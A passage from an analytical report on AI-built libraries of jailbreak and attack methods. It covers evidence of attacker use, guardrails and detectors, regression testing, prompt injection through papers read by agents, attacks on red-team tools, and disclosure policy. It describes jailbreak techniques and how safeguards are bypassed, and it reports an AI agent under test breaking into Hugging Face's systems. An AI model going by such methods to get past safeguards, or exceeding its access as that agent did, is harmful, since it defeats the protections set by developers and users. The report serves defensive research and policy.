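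This skill is very close in form to the systems that read papers, because somebody condensed a large body of published security knowledge into it. But that knowledge came from bug reports, not research papers, and the skill was meant to help a model notice flaws in code, which is as useful to a defender as to an attacker. In Google's judgement, the skill could direct a model to mistakes in a program's logic that it would otherwise miss. Google reports no break-in that resulted from the skill and no comparison of the model with and without it.

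The same edition describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to have AI analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept. Google concludes that this gave the group a stronger stock of exploits than would have been practical without AI. If so, APT45 has been collecting attacks from material about known flaws, which is much of what an attack library does. Google doesn't say how many of the exploits worked or whether an agent could search and reuse them.

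An attacker whom Google suspects of links to China gave an agent a memory system during an operation against a Japanese technology company. The memory tracked the systems the agent could attack, so the agent could switch tools without losing track of its progress. A memory like this isn't an attack library, because it holds knowledge about one target, and most of that would be useless against the next.

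Google also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and is highly confident that they used AI to help develop it. They planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google may have stopped them. The exploit could not have come from a library of published attacks, because nobody had published the flaw.

Most of this evidence concerns attacks on software. Attackers jailbreak models to get help with hacking, but the jailbreaks Google describes were simple false stories about who was asking and why. Attackers who can get help this way have little reason to build a library of methods from research papers.

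### What the lack of a confirmed case can show

Investigators usually see what an attack did to the victim but not where the attacker got the method. An exploit leaves much the same traces whether it came from a library, from GitHub or from an agent that had just written it, and the library would stay on the attacker's machine.

Investigators could examine exploit_agent, UAT-10147's tools and the tools of VULONE's operator because all three operators left a server exposed. Reported cases therefore over-represent careless attackers. They probably over-represent clumsy tools too, since GTIG says autonomous frameworks currently leave a noisy trail that makes them easier to detect. An attacker who kept a private library and used it sparingly would be much less likely to appear in a report. A jailbreak may have no victim to report it, and only the model's provider could see the conversations.

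How much the silence means depends on how many attackers would have to have stayed hidden. If *n* attackers use such libraries and each independently has a probability *d* of exposure, the chance that none comes to light is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 2 percent. With 20 such attackers, the chance of no confirmed case is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. With 200, it is about 2 percent. On that assumption, the lack of a confirmed case would be strong evidence against widespread use but almost no evidence against use by a few groups. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, and it may be far lower.

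*RedDarwin* appeared in October 2026 and *Paper2Skill* in November, so criminals have had little time to copy them. Investigations also take time. Talos first reported in August that UAT-10147 was using agents, and it published its analysis of the group's server in December. Even if attackers had begun using paper-derived libraries in the autumn, the public might not know yet. Security companies reported most of the known cases, but model providers see a different part of the activity and may know of others.

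Another possibility is that attackers have little use for such libraries so far. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Newsweek that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. They can already do that with existing exploits and agentic frameworks. This is plausible for software attacks, and UAT-10147's results support it, but that could change if defenders patched faster or models became harder to jailbreak with simple stories.

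Switzerland's cybersecurity agency says that the number of AI agents reachable from the internet has almost doubled since October 2026, but that count can't settle the question because it includes defenders' agents and doesn't show what any of them has stored. Direct evidence would most likely come from another exposed or seized server. If the attacker had kept the lineage of each stored attack, as *RedDarwin* does, investigators could identify the source papers from the files. Without a lineage, they would have to infer the source by comparing the attacks with published methods, and a close match could also mean that the attacker had read the paper themselves.

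## What defenders gain from the same libraries

An attack library can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers use them. The case for building one on those grounds depends on four premises:

1. Defenders need up-to-date attacks, because defences that stop old attacks may miss new ones.
2. Adding new attacks by hand takes too long.
3. Defenders will actually run the tests.
4. They can fix the weaknesses that the tests reveal.

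Attackers can use a published library whether or not defenders do. If nobody runs the tests, or nobody can fix what they reveal, the library mostly helps attackers.

### How quickly defences go out of date

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. A detector is a model that labels each message as a jailbreak or an ordinary request. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

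Another version of the detector retrained itself every week on its own labels, so nobody had to label anything after the first month. With both detectors set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of ordinary requests, the self-trained one caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks and the unchanged one caught 95.8 percent. Retraining with correct labels for every message did no better than self-training.

Most of the jailbreak traffic is simulated. The researchers randomly sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 attacks shared on a website, giving more weight to attacks that were popular or gaining votes at the time. They also assumed attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

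Self-training works only while attacks change gradually. On two types of automated attack that were absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught 10 and 14 percent of the attempts that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which looks at the model's behavior rather than the message's wording, caught 51 and 79 percent. A library of newly published attacks could help by supplying examples of a new type before anyone uses it against the model.

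The same study gives less support to the idea that defenders must add attacks within hours. In the last month of the data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly. But people wrote those attacks by hand in 2023, and attacks that agents write may change faster.

### Updating a defence from new attacks

*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them soon after they appear, rather than look for a defence that resists every jailbreak. The Chinese security company Sangfor now does something similar with its guardrail, a small model that screens a larger model's inputs and outputs.

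Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Sangfor, describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how agents help update a guardrail against new jailbreaks. Staff collect the jailbreaks from customers, internal red teaming, recent preprints and security forums. Once they confirm a threat, agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, but not counting the time before anyone notices the threat or the review before release. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours and could handle only three or four threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

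The paper gives detailed results for six of the threats: three jailbreak techniques and three harmful topics that the guardrail hadn't covered. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and fall when the guardrail misses an attack or blocks a harmless request.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
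| 2. Harmful topic | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3. Harmful topic | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4. Harmful topic | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5. Jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6. Jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

For threats 2 to 6, updates aimed at other threats raised the score by about 7 points on average, and the update aimed at the threat itself raised it by about 36. The guardrail improved little against a threat until it had examples of it, which supports the claim that defenders need current attacks. But Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 threats came from preprints, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from published research.

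*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, describes a way to prepare models for attacks that don't exist yet. The researchers hypothesized that most new jailbreaks recombine elements of older ones. They automatically extracted these elements from 32 attack papers published over two years and condensed them into a smaller set. They could describe later attacks fairly well as combinations of a few earlier elements, and the descriptions improved as the set grew. They then trained models on many combinations of the elements instead of on complete attacks. The models became substantially better at resisting unseen attacks, including some that unfold over several messages, and still rarely refused harmless requests. The range of elements in the training data mattered as well as the amount of data.

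This is a strong argument for a broad library, because an agent that reads papers can collect a wide range of elements. It fits with *Claudini*, in which agents made most of their progress by recombining published methods. But research papers build on one another, so an attacker with a new idea might not fit the pattern.

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) developed GuardrailAgent, the defensive counterpart of an agent that builds attacks from papers. It searches for new jailbreak papers and stores a summary of each strategy, along with known jailbreak messages and examples of the answers they produce. It compares incoming messages and outgoing answers with this store. On one target model, it detected 93.9 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0 percent for Llama Guard 4, Meta's guardrail.

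The test was fairly easy because the three target models were old and weakly protected, and because the stored messages and the test attacks both came from public collections, so some may have been very similar. GuardrailAgent caught every example of several attacks that reuse fixed wording, but only 70 to 77 percent of examples of one attack that rewrites its messages as it goes. *DARWIN* (2026) instead continually trains a guardrail on examples from an attack system that also keeps changing. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0 percent of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guardrail in the comparison.

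### Testing against old and new attacks

A regression test checks that a change hasn't brought back an old problem. For an AI model, it means running known attacks again on every new version, because retraining can weaken existing defences. Tests with new attacks are meant to reveal weaknesses nobody has found yet. Sangfor runs both kinds of test before it releases a guardrail. The new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

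*Security Stress Test* (2026), by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This looks like a missing regression test. Even an out-of-date attack library would have been enough to find the weakness, provided it included this jailbreak.

A broad set of attacks can also reveal a serious weakness that an average conceals. The 9.1 percent average on GPT-OSS-120B in *Jailbreak Foundry* is an example. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded on 82 percent of requests and another on 51 percent. These two contribute nearly half of the average:

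(82 + 51.1) / (30 × 9.13) ≈ 49 percent

A smaller test could easily miss them. A tester who picked 10 of the 30 attacks at random would have a 67 percent chance of leaving out the most successful one (20/30) and a 44 percent chance of leaving out both (20/30 × 19/29). The average is also a poor measure of progress, because completely blocking the most successful attack would lower it only from 9.1 to 6.4 percent.

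*Jailbreak Foundry* is meant to become a continually updated benchmark, with fixed versions and regression tests so that people can compare results from different dates. The paper suggests that a small but diverse set of attacks may be enough to test a defence, though it is hard to know which attacks to include without first running the larger set.

### Whether defenders run the tests

Several outside organisations already test new models with collections of attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports, and the company runs its benchmarks on each new release. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI speaker describes finding and reporting attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic systems and helping both companies fix them.

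These examples show that defenders use attack collections, but not that they need a library built by an agent. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, and FAR.AI built its own toolkit, which automatically combines elements of known jailbreaks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI used that toolkit to test four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

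According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known type with an existing defence, and some of the successful jailbreaks used elements that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. The developers of the weaker models therefore either hadn't run tests like these or hadn't acted on the results, and a shortage of recent attacks wasn't their main obstacle. A new library would help them only if it led them to run such tests and act on the results, perhaps because public rankings embarrassed them or customers demanded better results.

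### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A developer can fix a hosted model for every user at once, and updating a separate detector is much quicker than retraining the model. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while developers can update a detector every week.

In an emergency, the developer can also withdraw a hosted model. In 2026 the US government had Claude Fable 5 taken offline days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic later restored access and published a list of the harms that its safety classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent.

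Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and an attacker can run an old copy without any guardrail. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, therefore tests open-weight models without separate safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' own services.

Defenders can still use a library to protect services built on open-weight models. A bank whose customer chatbot runs on such a model can put a guardrail in front of it and keep that guardrail up to date. This stops customers from misusing the bank's chatbot, but has no effect on an attacker with a private copy of the model. The library's results can also help the model's developer improve its next model.

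Releasing a library may also do less harm when the target is an open-weight model, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less and may not need a jailbreak.

### Who pays for fixes, and how long they take

Developers, rather than the people who build a library, usually pay for retraining, guardrails and rewards to outside researchers who report problems. The guardrails can be expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the same kind of defence added 23 percent to computing costs, which made it harder to deploy. The newer version costs much less. GuardrailAgent costs $6,000 to $9,000 per million messages and takes about 10 seconds if it checks both the message and the answer.

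Money and effort don't guarantee a complete fix. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, but found narrower ones.

Little is publicly known about how long large developers take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that developers set their own timetables and don't promise to act on reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

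Both of them find jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they would benefit from better treatment of researchers. Their proposal would still produce the missing evidence, because they want an independent organisation to receive reports, coordinate fixes and publish how long each model's developer takes to fix a reported jailbreak.

### Costs to people who aren't attacking

A guardrail that learns from attacks also blocks some honest users, and even a low error rate affects many people because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is a jailbreak. At the rates Chang and colleagues report, the two guardrails would do the following with a million messages:

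| Guardrail | Jailbreaks caught, of 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged, of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 720 | about 1,000 |
| GuardrailAgent | 939 | about 16,000 |

GuardrailAgent would catch 219 more jailbreaks but also flag about 15,000 more harmless messages, or 68 for each extra jailbreak caught. The real numbers could be quite different, because an AI model wrote the harmless test messages. *DARWIN*'s 95.0 percent is hard to judge without a figure for wrongly blocked messages. Artificial Analysis scores models on both the harmless requests they answer and the harmful ones they refuse, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

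Authorised testers who use attack agents face a different risk, because the system they are testing may attack them. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents for offensive security, seven of which can load skills. They found that an attacker who controlled only the system under test, and knew nothing about the tester, could take over the tester's own machine in 10 of the 12 cases. This was possible even though most of the 12 agents ran their tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent such takeovers, and the researchers turned on any available optional protections.

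Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing these tools to assume that the model may do anything, including act maliciously. The surrounding software should limit what the model can reach, which would also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes. The researchers work for a security company, and their results come from tests, not from known attacks on testers.

An agent that reads papers has a similar problem, because a paper or its code could contain text meant to mislead the agent. *Jailbreak Foundry* says that future versions should treat papers and their code as untrusted. A misleading paper could cause the agent to add a faulty test to the library, and a developer who relied on that test might think a model was safer than it was. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, partly to keep bad examples out of its training data. GuardrailAgent updates its store without human review,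 which is faster but gives up that protection.

### How to tell whether a library helped defenders more

The most direct evidence that defenders benefit would be a record of fixes that developers made because of the library. For each fix, the record would need to include when the attack entered the library, when the developers learned of the weakness, when they fixed it and the result of a later test. It would also have to show that they wouldn't have found the weakness just as quickly without the library. Sangfor's 14 updates come closest, but they cover one product and don't separate published research from other sources.

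The time to fix matters because a published library may increase attacks until the fix arrives. Suppose a library multiplies the number of successful attacks per day by *k*, and changes the time to a fix from *T*₀ to *T*₁. If the fix stops the attacks completely, the library reduces the total number of successful attacks only when

*k* × *T*₁ < *T*₀

If the library doubles the daily number of successful attacks, the fix has to arrive in less than half the time to reduce the total. In the least favourable case, Sangfor cut its update time from 40 to 24 hours, though it did so by automating updates and not with a library. A library that saved that much time would reduce the total if it increased daily attacks by less than about 67 percent (40 / 24 ≈ 1.67). Downloaded copies of an open-weight model never receive the fix, so any increase in attacks continues for as long as people use those copies.

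The number of attacks prevented is the hardest part to measure. A provider can count how many attempts a new defence blocks, but some of the blocked attackers will switch to another method or model and succeed. The provider would need to check whether the total number of successful attacks fell, including those that used other methods. If developers received a library at different times, researchers could also compare how quickly each developer fixed the same weaknesses before and after getting it.

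## What authors, venues and platforms release and withhold

Whether defenders get an attack library before attackers do depends on what its authors publish and who can request what they withhold. Conferences, code-hosting sites and AI companies also affect this, mostly through rules written before agents could build such libraries.

### Full and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about what to do with a newly found flaw. Supporters of full disclosure publish the details at once, so that users can protect themselves and to put pressure on the vendor to act. Supporters of coordinated disclosure tell the vendor privately and publish after it has had time to prepare a fix. According to Happe and colleagues, security practitioners argued for full disclosure, while vendors and emergency response teams prefer coordination. A deadline is a common compromise.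 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes.

Coordinated disclosure works only if the vendor can handle the volume of reports. Happe and colleagues report that cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices, received a record number of security reports in 2025, largely because people were submitting AI-generated ones. The share that proved valid fell from the usual 15 percent to 5 percent. The project stopped paying rewards in early 2026. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. Mozilla, a much larger organisation, identified 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. A small project with a similar increase could struggle to meet a 90-day deadline.

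Coordinated disclosure is harder for an attack library than for a single exploit. A researcher with one exploit can notify the vendor and wait for a patch before publishing, but a collection of general methods has no single vendor to notify and no patch to wait for. Happe and colleagues compare building an attack agent to teaching students penetration testing.

Jailbreak researchers can fairly easily work out whom to notify. *Jailbreak Foundry*, for example, targets ten models from only four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Deciding how long to wait is harder, because authors who waited for a complete fix might never publish.

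One partial solution is to treat a library's findings separately from the library. Happe and colleagues want any specific flaw that an agent finds to go through coordinated disclosure, as if a person had found it. Zhang and colleagues, who built MemoAttack, likewise want researchers to tell the affected model providers before spreading the details widely. Researchers still have to decide what to do with the library itself.

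### What the papers say and what they publish

Authors' statements about misuse don't reliably predict how much they release:

| System | What the authors say | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | It may make misuse easier, so people should release it responsibly | Code and the main prompts for its agents |
| *Paper2Skill* | It produces reusable material for red teaming | Prompts, file formats and pseudocode for the system |
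| JailbreakSkill, by Wen and colleagues | Red teaming finds weaknesses before deployment; the paper may contain offensive text | Code and a description of each of the 16 initial skills |
| MemoAttack, by Zhang and colleagues | Only for authorised testing, with controlled access to sensitive material | Overall results, pseudocode and a redacted account of the stored attacks |

*Jailbreak Foundry* concedes in its impact statement that the system could help attackers, and calls for "responsible deployment and release practices". The statement doesn't name any such practices or specify who should have the code, on what terms, or whether anything should stay private. The authors may have concluded that open release was the responsible choice, but they give no reasons that others could check.

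The disclaimer in Wen and colleagues' paper only warns readers that they may find some of the text offensive. It does not limit what people do with the code.

Zhang and colleagues want researchers to treat prompts, logs and memory records as sensitive, because these may contain reusable attack strategies. They say any public version should be sanitised, access-controlled and tied to a clear defensive purpose. Their paper leaves out the harmful goals, the successful jailbreaks and the target models' harmful answers. These rules are useful, but someone would still have to run the access controls and judge whether a purpose was defensive.

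For most of these systems, redaction protects the contents of one library but not the method of making another. If *Jailbreak Foundry* had released its system and withheld the 30 finished attacks, anyone with the system and the source papers could have rebuilt the attacks.

Results can be sensitive too. *RedDarwin* and *Jailbreak Foundry* both publish success rates for individual attacks on individual models. These rates help developers decide what to test first, but they could also help attackers choose which attacks to try on a given model.

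### Two partial releases

Some researchers publish enough to support their conclusions and withhold the rest. Dhakal and colleagues, who compared plain coding agents with specialised hacking systems, released their testing software, agent configurations, prompts and two redacted agent logs. They kept the full logs private to avoid distributing a collection of attack code.

They also released a table with 1,456 rows, one for each attempt. This covers the whole study, since seven combinations of agent, model and prompt each made two passes through 104 tasks:

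7 × 2 × 104 = 1,456

Anyone can therefore check the success counts and costs, but outsiders can't see how the agents succeeded. This matters because agents sometimes take shortcuts, as Mythos Preview did in *ExploitGym*. The paper recommends that future studies publish "enough per-challenge traces to support failure analysis", and two redacted examples fall well short of that. Giving the full logs to a few independent reviewers would have partly met this need without making the logs public.

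Another option is gated release, where material goes only to people who have been checked or have accepted conditions. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) describe 1,554 requests for malicious code, meant for testing whether models refuse. Once the paper is final, they plan to share the text of these requests with "bona fide" researchers who ask for it. The labels and the software that produced them will be open to everyone.

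Young and Moody permit three uses of their prompts: measuring refusals, research on safety training, and studying how refusal works inside a model. They forbid training models to produce more malicious code, using the prompts in real attacks, and using them to bypass the filters of deployed systems. They also promise to remove a source's prompts within 30 days if its original authors object.

All the prompts came from four public collections, so restricting access mainly protects the work of selecting and sorting them. Most entries are plain requests that state a goal but no method, so they would help an attacker much less than a library of working attack templates. Even so, Young and Moody's conditions are far more specific than a general appeal for responsible release.

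### The MLCommons approach

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, has explained its release decisions in unusual detail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with single-message jailbreaks. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 percent of the plain requests and 18.65 percent of the jailbreaks.

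Maple and colleagues ask whether each item they might release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They also consider how severe the weakness is, whether anyone can fix it, whether attacks carry over to other models and whether attackers could use them at scale. Because nobody can take back a published result, they treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

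These principles led to the following division:

| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and how much the attacks weakened it | Each model's results by type of harm or type of attack |
| Results by type of harm or attack, pooled across models | The identity of the attacks |
| Scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates | Attack prompts, attack code and the judge's detailed settings |

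MLCommons took all its attacks from existing papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but it doesn't reveal which ones it used. It therefore doesn't consider an attack being public enough reason to republish it in a tested, ready-to-use form. Part of the reason is specific to benchmarks, because developers who knew the exact tests could train their models to pass them without making the models safer in general.

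More severe harms don't always lead to more secrecy. For weapons capable of mass harm, Maple and colleagues expect to publish nothing more detailed than results pooled across all models, because the need for specialist knowledge holds attackers back and the worst outcomes would be catastrophic. Content that sexually exploits children has no lawful use, but MLCommons expects to publish each model's results in future because child-safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

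It will do so only when it can give margins of error. The benchmark has 24 base prompts for each type of harm. If a model gave unsafe answers to plain requests 11 percent of the time, the standard error for one type of harm would be

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 24) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

which is almost as large as the average effect of the jailbreaks. The judge's mistakes would add to this. Some of the withheld results would therefore have been too uncertain to be much use to defenders anyway.

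Maple and colleagues keep the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers to examine, so that secrecy doesn't prevent outside checks. One member of the consortium has already reviewed the attack software, but a review by an organisation outside the consortium would be more convincing.

### The MLCommons criteria applied to *Jailbreak Foundry*

Published facts about *Jailbreak Foundry* are enough to work through most of these criteria.

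- **Effort:** The system turns a paper into a working attack in about half an hour, which clearly saves effort compared with working from the paper by hand. The saving is smaller for an attacker who already has a coding agent, especially since official code was available for 22 of the 30 attacks.
- **Transfer between models:** Twenty of the 30 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests on six or more of the ten models. Thirteen reached 70 percent on at least six.
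- **Scale:** The software can run a set of tests across several models and collections of requests automatically.
- **Fixes:** Four of the ten models are open-weight, so their developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.
- **Severity:** This is the hardest to assess, because a success rate on AdvBench doesn't show how much harm the answers could do.

On balance, these criteria favour restricting the software. The authors could still have published each model's average, the comparisons with the original papers and their classification of attack methods. They could have shared the attack code, the prompts and the table of attacks by model only with approved reviewers.

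That would have defeated much of the project's purpose, which is to let people rerun published attacks on new models. The MLCommons question mainly concerns how much a release helps attackers, whereas Happe and colleagues suggest that authors should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. By that standard, the decision is much less clear-cut, because *Jailbreak Foundry* also exposed weaknesses in GPT-OSS-120B that a smaller collection could have missed.

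### What conferences require

Major conferences usually ask authors to explain what they release, and seldom tell them what to withhold. The rules of four of them, as they stood in 2025, show the range:

- The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected authors to protect users of vulnerable systems, usually by telling the vendor. It considered a gap of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with that duty.
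- USENIX Security required a discussion of ethics and a statement of which materials the authors would share. Sharing was the default, and authors who kept something back had to explain why.
- NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, included a question about safeguards in its compulsory checklist. It applied to data and models with a high risk of misuse.
- ICML, another machine learning conference, required a statement of the work's broader impact. It offered a standard sentence for authors who saw no consequences that they needed to highlight.

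The IEEE window suits a flaw in one product better than a library of general methods. The USENIX rule favours openness, because authors have to justify withholding material but not sharing it. An impact requirement can produce a short call for responsible release, like the one in *Jailbreak Foundry*, if nobody asks for details.

Happe and colleagues want conferences and journals to require a structured assessment with each paper. Authors would estimate how the benefits divide between attackers and defenders, describe their safeguards, and say whether they could reverse the release and how easily others could deploy the material. They would also describe how others could modify the software and which actions it can't reliably refuse. The last point matters for agents because users can replace the underlying model.

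A stricter option comes from biology, where institutions review some research before publication because people might misuse it. Happe and colleagues suggest that boards could judge high-risk security research in the same way. They also point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas an existing language model costs very little to use. Preventing misuse would therefore depend more on review in security than in biology.

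Conference rules also tend to come too late to stop a release. *Jailbreak Foundry* was still a preprint in July 2026, but its code was already public. Reviewers can reject a paper or ask for changes, but they can't retrieve code that people have downloaded. Young and Moody avoided this problem by keeping their prompts private during peer review.

### GitHub's policy on exploit code

For many authors, GitHub's rules matter first. GitHub hosts the code for both *Jailbreak Foundry* and JailbreakSkill. Its policy on exploits grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when a researcher posted a proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, but attackers were already breaking into servers that didn't have them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours.

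Critics said GitHub seemed to be protecting its owner, since it hosted many exploits for other companies' products. GitHub's defenders replied that publishing the code while so many servers were exposed would help criminals. GitHub invited public comments on its rules in April 2021 and adopted a new version in June.

GitHub's new policy explicitly allows dual-use security research, including exploits and malware shared for study. It forbids using GitHub itself to support unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malicious programs or control infected machines. If attackers widely abuse a piece of dual-use content on the site in an ongoing campaign, GitHub may restrict access to it, normally by requiring users to log in. It removes content only as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

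Under GitHub's rules, an attack library shared for red teaming can generally stay online. The policy mainly covers technical damage, such as lost data or systems that stop working, which a jailbreak skill does not cause directly. GitHub also responds to abuse that is already happening, while MLCommons tries to judge the risk before publication. By the time GitHub acts, other people may have copies, as happened with CyberStrikeAI.

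### Verified access for security work

AI companies can control who uses their models to run a public attack library, but not who downloads it. Their filters also hinder honest testers, as OpenAI's default filters did in *ExploitGym*. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax some restrictions for people who show that they do legitimate security work.

Happe and colleagues recommend that companies keep models with strong attack abilities on their own servers, check customers' identities, monitor what customers do and be able to withdraw their access. These controls may not help for long, since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

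Filters can also hinder urgent defence. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent being tested on its hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate, but according to Happe and colleagues, the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards. The company used an open-weight model instead. Verification can help in an emergency only if it is already in place.

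### Earlier or fuller access for defenders

Verified access is one form of differential access, which gives defenders earlier or fuller access than everyone else. A developer might publish weak tools openly, give approved testers stronger ones and restrict the most dangerous to a few trusted organisations. It could also run the tests on a defender's behalf, so the attacks never leave its systems. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Claude Mythos Preview, applied the same principle to a model.

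A developer can choose recipients by how securely an organisation would handle the material and how many people depend on its work. A company that makes an operating system does well on both criteria, because each flaw it fixes protects all its users. Schools, hospitals and water companies are frequent targets but may not have the staff to use an attack library safely, so they would have to rely on their suppliers. Students, independent researchers and small companies may also miss out, even if they have the necessary skills.

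Somebody also has to decide who qualifies for access, and a company could favour its customers or turn away critics and competitors. Governments may intervene too. Happe and colleagues cite a report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. They also note that most companies that could act as gatekeepers are American or Chinese, so defenders elsewhere may have little say.

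Leaks are harder to prevent as more defenders get access. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of leaking the library, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If, for example, each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent with 20 recipients and 87 percent with 200. Attackers would also have a reason to break into the recipients' systems. A service that runs tests without handing over the files reduces the risk of a leak, but its users have to trust results they can't fully inspect.

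Restricting access to the attacks harms replication because researchers outside the approved group can't rerun them, find mistakes or check whether a defence works as well as its developer claims. If the target model's developer also decides who gets access, it can influence who evaluates its product.

A restricted release gives defenders a head start that lasts only until attackers build or obtain something similar. It therefore makes more sense for newly derived attacks, like *RedDarwin*'s, than for copies of published ones, which an agent can recreate much faster.

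### The case for open release

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers can spot the inconsistent figures in the *Jailbreak Foundry* and AutoRedTeamer papers only because both papers report detailed results and not just averages. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that openness helps others reproduce results, and they note that JailbreakBench requires submitters to publish their attacks.

Publication also puts pressure on developers, who may send only an automated reply to a private report, as xAI did to Barton-Cooper's. Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that companies neglect problems their customers can't see. A public attack library lets customers test a product themselves and ask why a known attack still works.

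Sharing attacks only with trusted partners would exclude many useful defenders. The defences in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* and GuardrailAgent depend on published attack papers, and neither would work as well if authors described their attacks only to a few large companies. Small developers need attacks to test their own models, and students need them to learn how to defend systems. Happe and colleagues say that earlier studies of hacking courses also concluded that students need to learn about attacks, though those studies recommended supervision and codes of conduct as well.

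Restricting access can also affect honest people more than criminals. A researcher whose request is refused will usually give up or work on something else, whereas a criminal can look for a leaked copy or have an agent build a replacement. For example, Fortra's checks on Cobalt Strike's customers didn't stop criminals from using cracked copies. Restricting access still has some value if it makes attackers spend more time or money.

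Secrecy about how a tool works offers less protection than it used to. Happe and colleagues observe that language models can now analyse compiled programs and convert them back into readable source code. Authors who release a tool without its source may therefore make it harder for honest users to inspect while hiding little from a determined attacker.

The arguments for release are strongest for scoring software, error rates and results, which outsiders need to check a study. They also support releasing copies of published attacks, since withholding them barely delays a capable attacker. They are weaker for new attacks, especially those on open-weight models.

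Authors who are unsure whether to release material can delay, because they can always publish it later but can't take it back. Delay has a downside if the developers do nothing in the meantime. Announcing a release date in advance, as Project Zero does with software flaws, would keep some pressure on them to act, though the authors would have to choose the date themselves.
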